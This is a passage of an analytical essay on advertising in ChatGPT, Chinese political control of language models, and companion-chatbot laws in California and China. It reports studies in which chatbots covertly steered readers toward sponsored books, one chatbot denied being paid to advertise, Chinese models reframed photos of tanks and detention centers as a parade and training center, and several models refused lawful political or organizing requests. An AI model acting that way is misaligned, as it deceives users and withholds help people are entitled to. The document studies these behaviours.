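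*Advertising Will Change AI* (2026), a post from the Canadian internet law clinic CIPPIC, argues that the advertiser becomes a second customer and "the one with the real money". This is not yet true of OpenAI. The company expects about $35 billion in revenue for 2026, so ads would supply less than a tenth of that even if the Cyber Monday rate had lasted all year. Much of the rest comes from subscribers and businesses. Employers who pay for finished code or reports don't want their staff to spend longer chatting.

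A company without advertisers can still profit from dependence. Someone who feels unable to make a decision without a chatbot will keep renewing a subscription, just as users of companion apps pay to keep a companion they can't bear to lose. The ideal subscriber in the table is someone who hardly uses the product but would never cancel. A company might get such customers by making a product that is valuable in emergencies, or by making people anxious about being without it.

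### Beside the answer or inside it

A reader can ignore an ad below a chatbot's answer, as they would an ad in a newspaper, but if an advertiser can change the answer itself, the reader may not know that it contains advertising.

Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes the first audit of ChatGPT's ads, in which Lurie and three colleagues created 91 simulated accounts and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers. All the ads they found appeared below the answers and were clearly separate from them. Accounts designed to resemble people from poorer neighborhoods were more likely to get ads. The odds of seeing an ad fell by about 2 percent for each additional $1,000 of median household income, which implies that they would be about a third lower in a neighborhood where the median was $20,000 higher. The researchers could not tell whether the difference came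 from advertisers' targeting, the simulated conversations or something else.

Clearly separating ads from answers on the screen does not prove that the answers are independent, because OpenAI could still favor advertisers through training or hidden instructions. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights makes this objection in *OpenAI's New Business Model* and notes that users cannot inspect how the company trains its models. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has favored advertisers this way. SE Ranking found that the advertiser was not among the answer's sources in 96 percent of ad placements, which is mildly reassuring.

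Outsiders would have trouble detecting a small bias toward advertisers because chatbots' advice varies so much. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues put 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google Search three times each, and the recommended products often changed between attempts. An auditor would have to repeat each question many times to distinguish a paid preference from chance variation. New European rules may make this easier. In August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, which subjects it to independent audits and gives researchers a right to access some of its data.

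The same researchers found that ChatGPT used phrases of personal preference, such as "my pick", in 79 percent of answers that recommended a product. Gemini did so in 7 percent and AI Overviews in 2 percent. Nothing suggests that advertisers paid for these picks, but people used to seeing them might find it hard to recognize a paid one.

People can connect a chatbot to outside tools, for example to search a database, and the model reads the tool's output before it answers. *Ads for Agents* (2026) found ads in the output of tools already in use. An advertiser might influence an answer this way without the agreement of the chatbot's maker, so OpenAI's promise about its own ads would not protect users from this.

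### An experiment with a biased bookseller

The best evidence on how altered answers could affect users comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). In the experiment, 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books each chose one from a catalog of about 5,500. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek v3.2. The software randomly marked one in five of the books it displayed as sponsored, so a person choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20 percent of the time.

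After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books they thought the system had promoted. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
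| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Talking to a chatbot made little difference unless the researchers had told it to promote sponsored books. It then persuaded people partly by neglecting the unsponsored books. It wrote an average of 67 fewer words about an unsponsored book than about a sponsored one, and it often attached warnings to the unsponsored ones. It rarely made up claims. The five models tested did not differ significantly in how well they persuaded, so a Chinese company could build an equally persuasive chatbot.

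The labels did not reduce persuasion by a statistically significant amount, but this does not establish that labels don't work. The researchers tested the unlabeled version in January and the labeled one in February, with different recruits. They had also designed the experiment to detect differences of about ten points, so they could easily have missed a real reduction of five or six. Still, most people chose a sponsored book even after a clear warning.

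In another experiment, however, about 1,500 people discussed policy questions with a chatbot, and those warned that it was meant to persuade them were persuaded less, according to *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026). People may be more guarded in a political argument than when they want help choosing a novel.

Users can also overlook a label. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Ads that Talk Back*, embedded ads in a chatbot's answers and gave 60 participants a disclosure modeled on the one Google uses in search. Twenty-nine neither noticed nor clicked on the disclosure. When one participant asked the chatbot whether someone was paying it to advertise, it said no, and the participant later complained, "It LIED to me."

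Salvi and colleagues also tested whether people stood by their choices. Each participant could keep the book or take a dollar instead, and between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again. In the three groups that had faced a persuasive chatbot, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept the book gave it up.

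This comes closer to measuring reflective endorsement than most of the research on feeds and flattery, because people learned how the influence worked and then reconsidered. Most of those who had kept their book still wanted it. However, they were choosing between the book and a dollar, so their answers don't show whether they preferred it to the book they would have chosen without the sales pitch. People who had seen the sponsorship labels from the start changed their minds just as often, so the researchers' account of the manipulation may have put some of them off more than the sponsorship did.

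The stakes were also low, since a customer steered from one well-liked novel to another loses little. The catalog came from readers' lists of the best books of the past two decades, and the software picked the sponsored ones at random, so they were on average as good as the rest. A paid recommendation for a loan or a medical treatment could do much more harm, and nobody has shown that people would be as easy to steer when more of their money is at risk. The experiment also measured only a single purchase, so it did not test whether a year of such advice would change what someone likes to read. That would be more relevant to the second claim, that commercial AI changes what people want.

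Users who suspect a bias can counter it with a short request. Wu and colleagues found that most of 23 models would recommend a more expensive sponsored flight when their instructions nudged them to. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments with twelve models and found that a user could remove the effect with a request of about thirty tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Harmful sponsored products remained a problem. The defense also depends on people knowing they need it, and in the book experiment only 22 percent of those who faced the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias.

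### Free access and the option to leave

OpenAI's main argument for ads is a good one: they let more people use ChatGPT with fewer limits or without paying. Eight dollars a month is a minor expense for an American lawyer but could be a serious one for a student in a poor country who uses ChatGPT as a tutor. If the alternative is a free plan with tighter limits, a ban on advertising would hurt poorer users the most. Ads can also help people find products they want and help small companies find customers.

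In February 2026, Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* reported on an unrepresentative poll of 409 adults in the United States, Britain and Canada, and concluded that the vast majority would tolerate some ads in exchange for free service. Their tolerance depended on whether they could easily ignore the ads and whether they believed the answers were unbiased, so it would not extend to the persuasive bookseller.

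People who dislike the ads can pay for a plan without them, switch to Claude, or stay on the free plan and turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day. A reviewer who tried the last option for TechRadar's *ChatGPT will let you ditch ads for free* was not sure it was worth it. Perplexity, an AI search company, tested ads in 2024 and 2025 but gave them up in February 2026, according to the anonymous website *Do ads influence ChatGPT's answers?*. Competition has therefore not forced every company to advertise, which counts against a strong version of the first claim.

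Few users seem to have left ChatGPT because of its ads. OpenAI said in March that it saw no effect on its measures of trust and that users rarely dismissed the ads. The number of weekly users kept growing afterwards. Labeled ads may bother very few people, or users may stay because switching is inconvenient, since a new chatbot lacks the information the old one has stored about them and may offer less for free. OpenAI's figures don't show which explanation is correct.

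Users' ability to switch chatbots protects them best against ads they can see. If ChatGPT covered every answer in banners, users would notice and could compare it with Claude the same day. But a shopper who didn't realize that a chatbot had understated the merits of a cheaper mattress would have no reason to switch, and might even recommend the chatbot to friends.

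## Political control of Chinese language models

The Chinese government publishes laws that prohibit chatbots from producing certain kinds of political content. It is more open about its influence than a company that let advertisers change its chatbot's answers, which would probably hide this from users. Fear of the Chinese government's control is a large part of the usual case for an American lead in AI.

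### From the law to the test

China's main rules for chatbots, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, took effect on August 15, 2023. They require AI services to uphold core socialist values, an official list of twelve that includes patriotism and harmony but also democracy and freedom. The list rules out little by itself, but the measures also prohibit content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system, harms the nation's image (which a true statement can do), or undermines national unity and social stability.

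The government enforces these rules through companies, as Pan and Xu (2026) explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. A company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering the public a service that could shape opinion or mobilize people. In 2024, 238 services completed this filing. The regulator also checks services after release. During a 2025 campaign against the "abuse of AI technology", it reported that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had become better at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content.

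A technical standard turns the law's broad terms into tests. The current version took effect in November 2025, and Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance firm, lists it as recommended rather than mandatory. But according to the translation in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), published by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the standard supports filing and evaluation. A company that ignored it would therefore presumably have trouble getting its service approved. CSET doubts that the government can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

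The February 2024 version, which AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* reproduces in English, requires a company to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. At least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The company must also prepare one set of questions that the model should refuse and another that it should answer. If testers draw 300 questions from each set, the model must refuse at least 285 from the first and no more than 15 from the second.

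The limit on refusals applies to questions a model should answer, which include some about China's political system and history. A company therefore can't pass by making its model refuse to discuss politics, and has to train it to discuss these subjects acceptably. CSET notes that, alongside its guidance on such answers, the standard covers risks that other countries also recognize, such as algorithmic bias and the disclosure of personal information.

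### Hosted services and downloaded models

Companies can start controlling a model's answers before they train it, by choosing its training data. The draft standard, described in Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*, requires a company to reject any source of training data if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or inappropriate. Later, the company can reward the model for politically acceptable answers, using the same kind of training that made GPT-4o flatter people. Finally, it can filter live conversations. The standard calls for a list of at least 10,000 keywords, and Pan and Xu found that some questions caused Baidu's Ernie Bot to suggest a change of topic and erase the conversation.

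A company's live filters affect only people who use its own service. Many Chinese companies also publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without the company's filter. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested Kimi K3 in July 2026 with 200 requests to write social media posts critical of China. The hosted service run by Moonshot, the model's developer, blocked 55 outright.

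Restrictions from training stay in the downloaded weights. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which DeepSeek's R1 censored political answers even outside the company's service, and smaller models trained on R1's answers inherited the behavior. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers who built products on Chinese models struggled to remove the official viewpoint. A Swedish company's customer could therefore get answers shaped by Chinese rules without knowing that the chatbot runs on a Chinese model. But Chinese regulators cannot stop that company from retraining the model or choosing another one.

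*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) documents that Chinese state media also influence American models through the text those models learn from. Messing, one of the researchers, later repeated the main tests on newer models and found that all of them answered more favorably about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Such evidence doesn't show that Beijing deliberately manipulated American companies' models (Fortune, 2026), but it does mean that an American lead would not by itself remove the Chinese state's influence on what people read.

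### Refusals, omissions and falsehoods

When a model refuses to answer, users at least know that they need to look elsewhere. When it leaves facts out, they may get several true sentences and no sign that anything is missing, and when it states a falsehood, they may believe it. Studies that count only refusals can therefore miss the more effective kinds of control.

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in 100 separate conversations per model where possible. The questions came from events that Chinese censors had scrubbed from social media posts, reports by Human Rights Watch, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The five American models refused less than 3 percent of the time.

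They also counted answers that left out all the key facts or got them wrong. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers did so, compared with about 8 percent for BaiChuan and ChatGLM, which was within the American models' range of 6 to 10 percent. Asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model said the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law" and did not mention the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. Another described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. Some of these errors may be ordinary mistakes by models trained on little text about the subject.

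Two findings suggest that regulation explains at least part of the gap in refusals. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models weren't simply worse at answering. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model released before the 2023 rules took effect, refused the least. Pan and Xu caution that neither finding proves regulation caused the refusals, since ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain why it refused less.

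In September 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and found that DeepSeek's echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The ratio sounds large partly because the rates were low. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with such narratives in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese answers in one set of questions. CAISI also has an interest in the result, since its announcement quoted the commerce secretary saying that "American AI dominates".

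Quelle and colleagues tested newer models on a different task and found much larger differences. They asked the models to write social media posts promoting 50 uncontroversial political claims, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics, and 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, such as that its army violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989. The table shows how often selected models wrote a post that kept the claim intact.

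| Model | Country | Uncontroversial claims | Claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | China | 96% | 18% |
| Kimi K3 | China | 88% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 96% | 41% |
| GLM 5.2 | China | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | United States | 95% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | United States | 98% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | United States | 70% | 83% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's drop of 18 points suggests that ordinary caution about heated subjects could explain some of the Chinese models' reluctance, but it is unlikely to explain drops of 55 to 78 points. GLM 5.2, which is also Chinese, showed almost no drop, so a model's origin does not determine how it behaves, at least in English. The models were also asked to write posts rather than answer questions, and a model that declines to write a post about Tiananmen Square might still tell a student what happened there.

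### From refusing to reframing

Chinese models may be learning to answer political questions in the government's terms instead of refusing them. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that can interpret images, seven of them Chinese. The researchers showed the models photographs of subjects such as Tibet and the Hong Kong protests, and in some trials named a subject without a picture. Other AI models judged each of the 21,708 answers, recording separately whether it refused, left out important facts, or promoted the government's account.

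They compared four generations of Qwen, the model family made by the Chinese company Alibaba:

| Generation | Refused | Promoted the official account |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Answers that promoted the official account usually replaced a sensitive description with a harmless one. One described a photograph of a column of tanks in Beijing as a military parade, and another described a photograph of a detention center in Xinjiang as a vocational training center. Someone who knew nothing about the photographs would have no reason to doubt these answers.

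One would expect this change from a standard that limits refusals on political subjects, but the study doesn't show that the standard caused it. The Qwen models also differ in size and design, and all of them are small. The comparison between countries is less certain than the trend. The main AI judge found the official account about three times as often in Chinese models' answers as in other models', but the ratio was 1.6 with a second AI judge. Human experts often disagreed about which answers promoted the official account.

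Omission was a poor sign of censorship. Around 85 percent of answers left out expected facts or got something wrong, and the models from outside China did so slightly more often than the Chinese ones. Most of these failures were harmless, as when a model described the people in a photograph without recognizing them. When answers that promoted the official account got the facts wrong, 57 percent of the failures involved invented or relabeled facts, compared with 13 percent for other answers.

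### The language of the question

Most people in China will ask their questions in Chinese, and many studies have found more political control in that language. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and found that its answers agreed with about 26 percent of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7 percent in English. Yang and colleagues found that asking in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of an answer that promoted the official account. The increase was similar for models from inside and outside China, which fits the explanation that models learn the official account from Chinese text.

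Language explains only part of the political control in Chinese models. In Pan and Xu's study, refusal rates differed much less between Chinese and English in the same model than between Chinese and American models. NewsGuard tested five Chinese models on ten false claims spread by pro-China sources and found nearly identical behavior in English and Mandarin. An English speaker who uses a Chinese chatbot may therefore encounter less political control than someone in Shanghai, but may still encounter some.

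### Criticism and organizing

Chinese censors have traditionally worried more about people acting together than about complaints. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that censors left much harsh criticism of the government on social media but removed posts that could mobilize people, even in support of the government. A government can learn from complaints about a corrupt mayor, but a crowd outside the mayor's office threatens its control.

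In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models draw the same line. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names, so the same petition might concern Beijing, Washington or an invented city. Four recent Chinese models, including Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6, refused 86 percent of the requests about China, 24 percent of those about a foreign democracy and 29 percent of those about the invented cities. Four American models also treated China as a sensitive subject, refusing 23 percent of the requests about China and none about the foreign democracy.

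The Chinese models also refused more often when a request involved organizing people. Among requests that supported the government, they refused 24 percent of those to express an opinion and 54 percent of those to organize. Among requests that opposed the government, the rates were 42 and 66 percent. A citizen who wants to organize a rally in support of the government may therefore get less help than one who wants to write a complaint about it.

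The models refused 42 percent of requests for plain criticism, which suggests they are stricter than the social media censors of 2013. They can tell criticism from organizing. When Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests instead of helping with them, three of the four models correctly labeled criticism without organizing 95 percent of the time, while the fourth refused to classify some requests. A likely explanation is that a company risks punishment for allowing forbidden content but loses little by blocking too much. If so, companies may be censoring more than the government intended, which also deprives it of complaints it might have learned from.

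The models avoided the request without openly refusing it in 23 percent of their Chinese answers to political requests, compared with only 2 percent of their English ones. They did this, for example, by directing the user to official channels. A student who asks for help with a petition might politely be given the address of a complaints office instead.

### Students who ignored an open internet

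These tests measure only what models write. The best evidence about what people come to believe is from an experiment that began in 2015, before chatbots were in wide use. In the experiment, reported in *The Impact of Media Censorship: 1984 or Brave New World?*, Chen and Yang (2019) gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet for 18 months. An earlier draft of the paper opens with Postman's comparison of the two novels.

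Chen and Yang's draft describes an experiment with 1,800 students. A control group kept the ordinary censored internet, while the others received a tool that bypassed the Great Firewall. At the time, the firewall blocked 9 of the world's 20 most popular news websites. Nearly half of those offered the tool never used it. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?* reports that fewer than 5 percent of students who received no further encouragement used the tool to read foreign news.

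For four months, the researchers also encouraged some students to read foreign news, first with newsletters about foreign websites and then with quizzes that paid small rewards. These students' time on the Chinese edition of *The New York Times* rose from almost none to 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept reading foreign news after the rewards ended. When the free access ran out, about 23 percent of the newly exposed students paid to keep it.

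The students also came to know more about events that China censors, such as the 2014 protests in Hong Kong, and became more pessimistic about the economy. Their trust in the government was 21 percent lower than that of students without access. They were more likely to plan on graduate school abroad, but no more likely to plan to protest. The overall change was moderate. The median student moved from the 47th percentile to the 55th on a combined measure of knowledge, beliefs and behavior.

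Fear does not seem to have kept the students from reading foreign news, since the websites would have been just as risky after the rewards ended. Chen and Yang think the students had underestimated what the news was worth to them. Reading it increased their trust in foreign outlets and the amount they would pay for access. Censorship can therefore be self-sustaining, because people who have never seen the censored material have little reason to look for it.

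The result is open to other readings because the experiment had no comparison group in a country with a free press. Students in Boston might also ignore a free subscription to a foreign newspaper. Paying people to read something also influences them, and a different newspaper might have changed the students' views differently. But the students who later spent their own money had seen both kinds of news, so their choice comes closer to reflective endorsement than their earlier lack of interest did.

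The students passed on little of what they learned. If one student learned about a sensitive event from foreign news, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. Chen and Yang used this figure to simulate giving many more students access. Access alone would leave censorship largely intact, but if every student also received the encouragement, enough would start reading foreign news for it to reach the whole student population. The government would presumably respond long before then.

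A chatbot might change people's demand for information more directly than a website can, because it can mention things its users never thought to ask about. A student who asks an uncensored chatbot about the history of Beijing might learn by accident about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. A censored one could answer thousands of such questions without mentioning the crackdown, leaving the student no reason to be curious about it.

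### Friction and distraction

Margaret Roberts, who also worked on the 2013 study and the research into training data, wrote *Censored* (2018) about how China censors without threatening people. Roberts distinguishes fear from two gentler methods, friction and flooding. Friction makes information slower, more expensive or more annoying to get. Flooding surrounds it with so much other material that few people notice it.

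The Great Firewall works largely by making blocked sites inconvenient to reach. Chen and Yang report that tools for getting around it cost between nothing and $25 a month, yet only about 3 percent of China's internet users regularly bought one. During the national legislature's annual session each March, the government temporarily shut off some of the cheaper tools. It could have blocked them far more thoroughly, but many businesses needed them. Chen and Yang quote Roberts's observation that the system "poses very few explicit constraints" for an ordinary citizen.

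Friction works badly when it interrupts something people already enjoy. When China suddenly blocked Instagram in September 2014, many users got tools to get back to their photographs. They then used the same tools to visit other blocked websites for the first time.

Flooding is closer to entertainment. In a 2017 study, King, Pan and Roberts estimated that the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million social media posts a year. Most of the posts they examined praised the country or changed the subject instead of arguing with the government's critics, often when a protest seemed possible.

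Roberts's work makes it hard to contrast a repressive China with a distracted America. Chinese citizens often miss news of a protest because a page loads too slowly and there is something else to watch, not because anyone has threatened them. An American who spends the evening on a feed may miss the same news for a similar reason.

The American can still leave the distraction more easily than a person in China can. Almost any newspaper's website opens as quickly as the feed, and the company that runs the feed cannot slow the newspaper's site down. In China, the government controls both the distraction and the obstacles to finding anything else.

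### What the state can punish

Friction is enough to deter most people, partly because the state can use force against those who persist. Liu Xiaobo went to prison after calling for political reform and an end to one-party rule. The journalist Gao Yu, the subject of another of Pan and Xu's test questions, was arrested. The regulator can fine companies or shut them down, and violations of the 2023 rules are handled under several national laws, including the Cybersecurity Law. Some chatbot users may face milder penalties, such as having their accounts suspended for repeatedly asking sensitive questions.

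People in China also have few ways to challenge the rules. Under the Administrative Litigation Law, a company can ask a court to review a fine, but it cannot ask the court to strike down the regulation behind it. China's constitution promises freedom of speech, but courts do not enforce it against the government. Citizens may suggest that officials review a rule, but the officials can ignore them. Newspapers and opposition parties, which might take up such a complaint in other countries, have no independence from the Communist Party.

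The Chinese government says its rules promote the healthy development of AI while protecting national security, the public interest and citizens' rights. According to the technical standard, generative AI has created many new risks and urgently needs a safety baseline. Some of this is reasonable. Like other countries, China wants chatbots to protect personal data and avoid discrimination, and it also regulates addiction and emotional dependence. Chinese developers also have a fair point about values. According to China Media Project (2025), the creators of two popular Chinese tests for language models, which include questions about China's political system, say they want to correct an imbalance toward Western languages and values.

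These reasons do not justify hiding what happened in 1989. A chatbot could explain Chinese history from a Chinese point of view without describing the tanks as a parade, and protecting public safety does not require keeping citizens from learning about a peaceful petition. The government could argue that open discussion would endanger stability, but its rules prevent citizens from hearing the opposing case and judging for themselves.

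### Political pressure on American models

The US government also tries to influence the political content of AI. In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the ideology to exclude. Officials must decide what counts as neutral, so the order gives them some power to favor companies whose models they like.

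The order directly restricts much less than the Chinese rules do, because it covers what the government buys, not what companies may offer the public. A company can turn down federal contracts and still sell the same model to everyone else, and it can challenge the government in court. A Chinese company has less choice, since it cannot legally offer the public a chatbot that fails the state's political requirements. The US order could still affect the public if a company changed its model for everyone to avoid maintaining a separate version for the government.

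## American and Chinese rules for feeds and companion chatbots

Both governments also regulate feeds and companion chatbots, and some of China's rules are stricter. If the Chinese state protects people from consumer capture better than American governments do, anyone assessing the usual case for an American lead has to weigh that against China's censorship.

### Companion chatbots

California's *SB 243*, signed in October 2025, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. That definition probably includes general assistants such as ChatGPT as well as apps like Replika. The company must say that the chatbot is a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and it must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break.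 The law does not forbid a company from making its users dependent on a chatbot.

China's internet regulator published draft rules on the same kind of product two months later. Its earlier AI rules had mostly concerned political and other content, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) described the draft as a significant expansion into psychological harm. The final version came out in April 2026 and took effect on July 15. It applies to AI that imitates a human personality and offers continuing emotional interaction, according to a Japanese translation of the full text by the law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Customer service bots, work assistants and educational tools are exempt unless they do this too.

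California then passed a second law, Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces its text. Newsom signed the law in September 2026, and most of its duties begin in July 2027.

| | SB 243 | Adam's Law | Chinese measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Reminder every three hours for known minors | Default limits for children of one hour per session and two hours per day | Reminder every two hours for all users |
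| Notice that the chatbot is AI | Known minors, and anyone who might be misled | Repeated notices for children | All users |
| Crisis procedure | Refer the user to a crisis service | If the danger is imminent, also notify a linked parent or connect the child to a helpline | Intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
| Romance with minors | Only sexual content restricted | Reasonable measures to prevent it | Virtual partners and relatives banned |
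| Emotional dependence | No rule | Reasonable measures against encouraging it in children | Inducing it banned for users of any age |
| Political content | No rule | No rule | Must not violate core socialist values |
| Private lawsuits | $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if higher | Actual damages for harmed children | No right to sue in the measures |

English summaries of the Chinese measures differ on who must get the two-hour reminder. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes it as applying only to users who show signs of dependence. The text of the measures requires a pop-up telling those users that they are talking to an AI, and a separate reminder for anyone who uses a companion continuously for two hours.

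The two countries differ most in how they treat adults. In California, a lonely man of forty who talks to a companion chatbot every night has almost no protection beyond the crisis procedure and, if he might be misled, a notice that he is talking to a machine. In China, a company may not cater to him so excessively that he becomes dependent and his real relationships suffer. It also may not make replacing his social life a goal of the service, or psychologically manipulate him into unreasonable decisions that harm his interests. These terms are vague enough that a company could argue about what counts as excessive, but California has no equivalent rules for adults.

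The Chinese rule on leaving is more precise. When a user asks to leave by closing a window, speaking or typing a keyword, the company must stop the service promptly and must not obstruct the user by continuing the conversation. This seems to forbid the farewell tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found on five companion apps, including the effective "one more thing" message. The rule is also hard to call paternalistic, because it only requires the company to respect a decision the user has already made.

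### What Adam's Law changes

For children, Adam's Law is in some ways more exact than the Chinese measures. A companion's memory of earlier conversations and its push notifications will be off by default, and only a parent will be able to turn them on. The company must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from:

- discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return often;
- claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion;
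- asking for purchases as necessary to maintain the relationship;
- flattering the child out of proportion to the context.

The list is almost a summary of the research on sycophancy and companions, and it addresses part of the third claim, that AI becomes more influential as it learns more about a user. However, the evidence for restricting memory is fairly limited. In the month-long British trial, a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations had no measurable effect on engagement or health, although the participants were adults.

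OpenAI supported the law, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). This counts against the idea that companies will always resist limits on engagement. A company that has already built parental controls may also welcome a law that makes its competitors build them.

Adam's Law is weaker in some respects than the headlines suggested. It limits children to their actual damages and requires emotional harm to amount to serious distress, whereas SB 243 lets an injured person claim at least $1,000 per violation. Public prosecutors can, however, seek up to $15,000 per affected child for an intentional violation of Adam's Law. Companies must hire independent auditors, but the first audits aren't due until 2029. Companies with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032, which probably covers most companies that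 make only companions.

Adam's Law also seems to leave a six-month gap. It repeals SB 243's special rules for minors without giving a later date for the repeal, so the repeal would normally take effect in January 2027, but the replacement rules don't start until July. In between, California would apparently not require companies to remind children to take a break, although the crisis procedure for all users would remain.

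### One article, two kinds of protection

Article 8 of the Chinese measures bars companion services from encouraging suicide, fostering dependence or manipulating users into harmful decisions. It also bans content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system, violates core socialist values or promotes "historical nihilism", the Communist Party's term for accounts of the past that undermine its own. A later article requires training data to conform to core socialist values.

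Suppose a woman in Beijing tells a companion chatbot about an uncle who was killed in 1989. China's measures protect her from a company that would use her grief to keep her talking or sell her something. But they also make it risky for the company to let the chatbot discuss honestly how he died. The chatbot may comfort her, but probably only by being vague about what happened.

Other duties could help or harm users, depending on who has power over the company. Users must supply their age and a guardian or emergency contact, whom the company must alert if the user appears to be in danger. An alert might save a life, but it might also expose someone who confides in a chatbot because they cannot confide in their family. Users can delete their chat history, and companies need consent to share conversations with third parties unless the law provides otherwise. That exception is worrying for anyone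 who discusses politics with a companion chatbot.

The consumer protections may still be sincere. A ban on inducing dependence would be useful in any country, with or without a ban on historical nihilism. China's rules combine the two because its government treats both as harmful content.

### What happened in July 2026

Chinese companies acted sooner and went further than the measures required. Tencent removed the companion service from its chatbot Yuanbao on June 30. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) reports that on July 15 ByteDance and Alibaba ended the companion features of their general assistants, Doubao and Qianwen, even though the measures allow adults to have virtual partners. Removing these features probably keeps a general assistant outside the measures entirely. Alibaba shut its service at once, while ByteDance gave Doubao's users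 three months to move their data to Maoxiang, its separate companion app.

Li Linlin, 24, had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years. She cried for days and told the Associated Press that it was as if their parents had separated them, according to ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026). Other users uninstalled the apps in protest, or uploaded their chat histories elsewhere to try to revive their companions. Some urged people to call the authorities to complain.

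Their reaction resembles the protests over GPT-4o, but Chinese users had less influence over the outcome. OpenAI could give in because the decision had been its own, whereas ByteDance would have had to satisfy a regulator. One woman repeated a common suspicion that the government wants women to have more children and sees virtual boyfriends as competition. The measures do not mention birth rates, and the suspicion may be wrong, but people in China have few ways to find out.

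Several other apps reported an influx of users from Doubao and Qianwen and began asking for identification. The measures may have moved users attached to their companions from general assistants to specialist apps, whose income depends even more on attachment. That could be an improvement if the specialist apps check ages and let people leave, but nobody has published figures that would show this.

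There is little evidence that either country's rules have changed how long people use companions or how they feel. Stories of grief show that some people lost something they valued, but not whether they were better or worse off a few months later. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors in which over 20 percent said they wanted to talk only to AI. The survey predates the rules, so it could serve as a baseline if the researchers repeated it.

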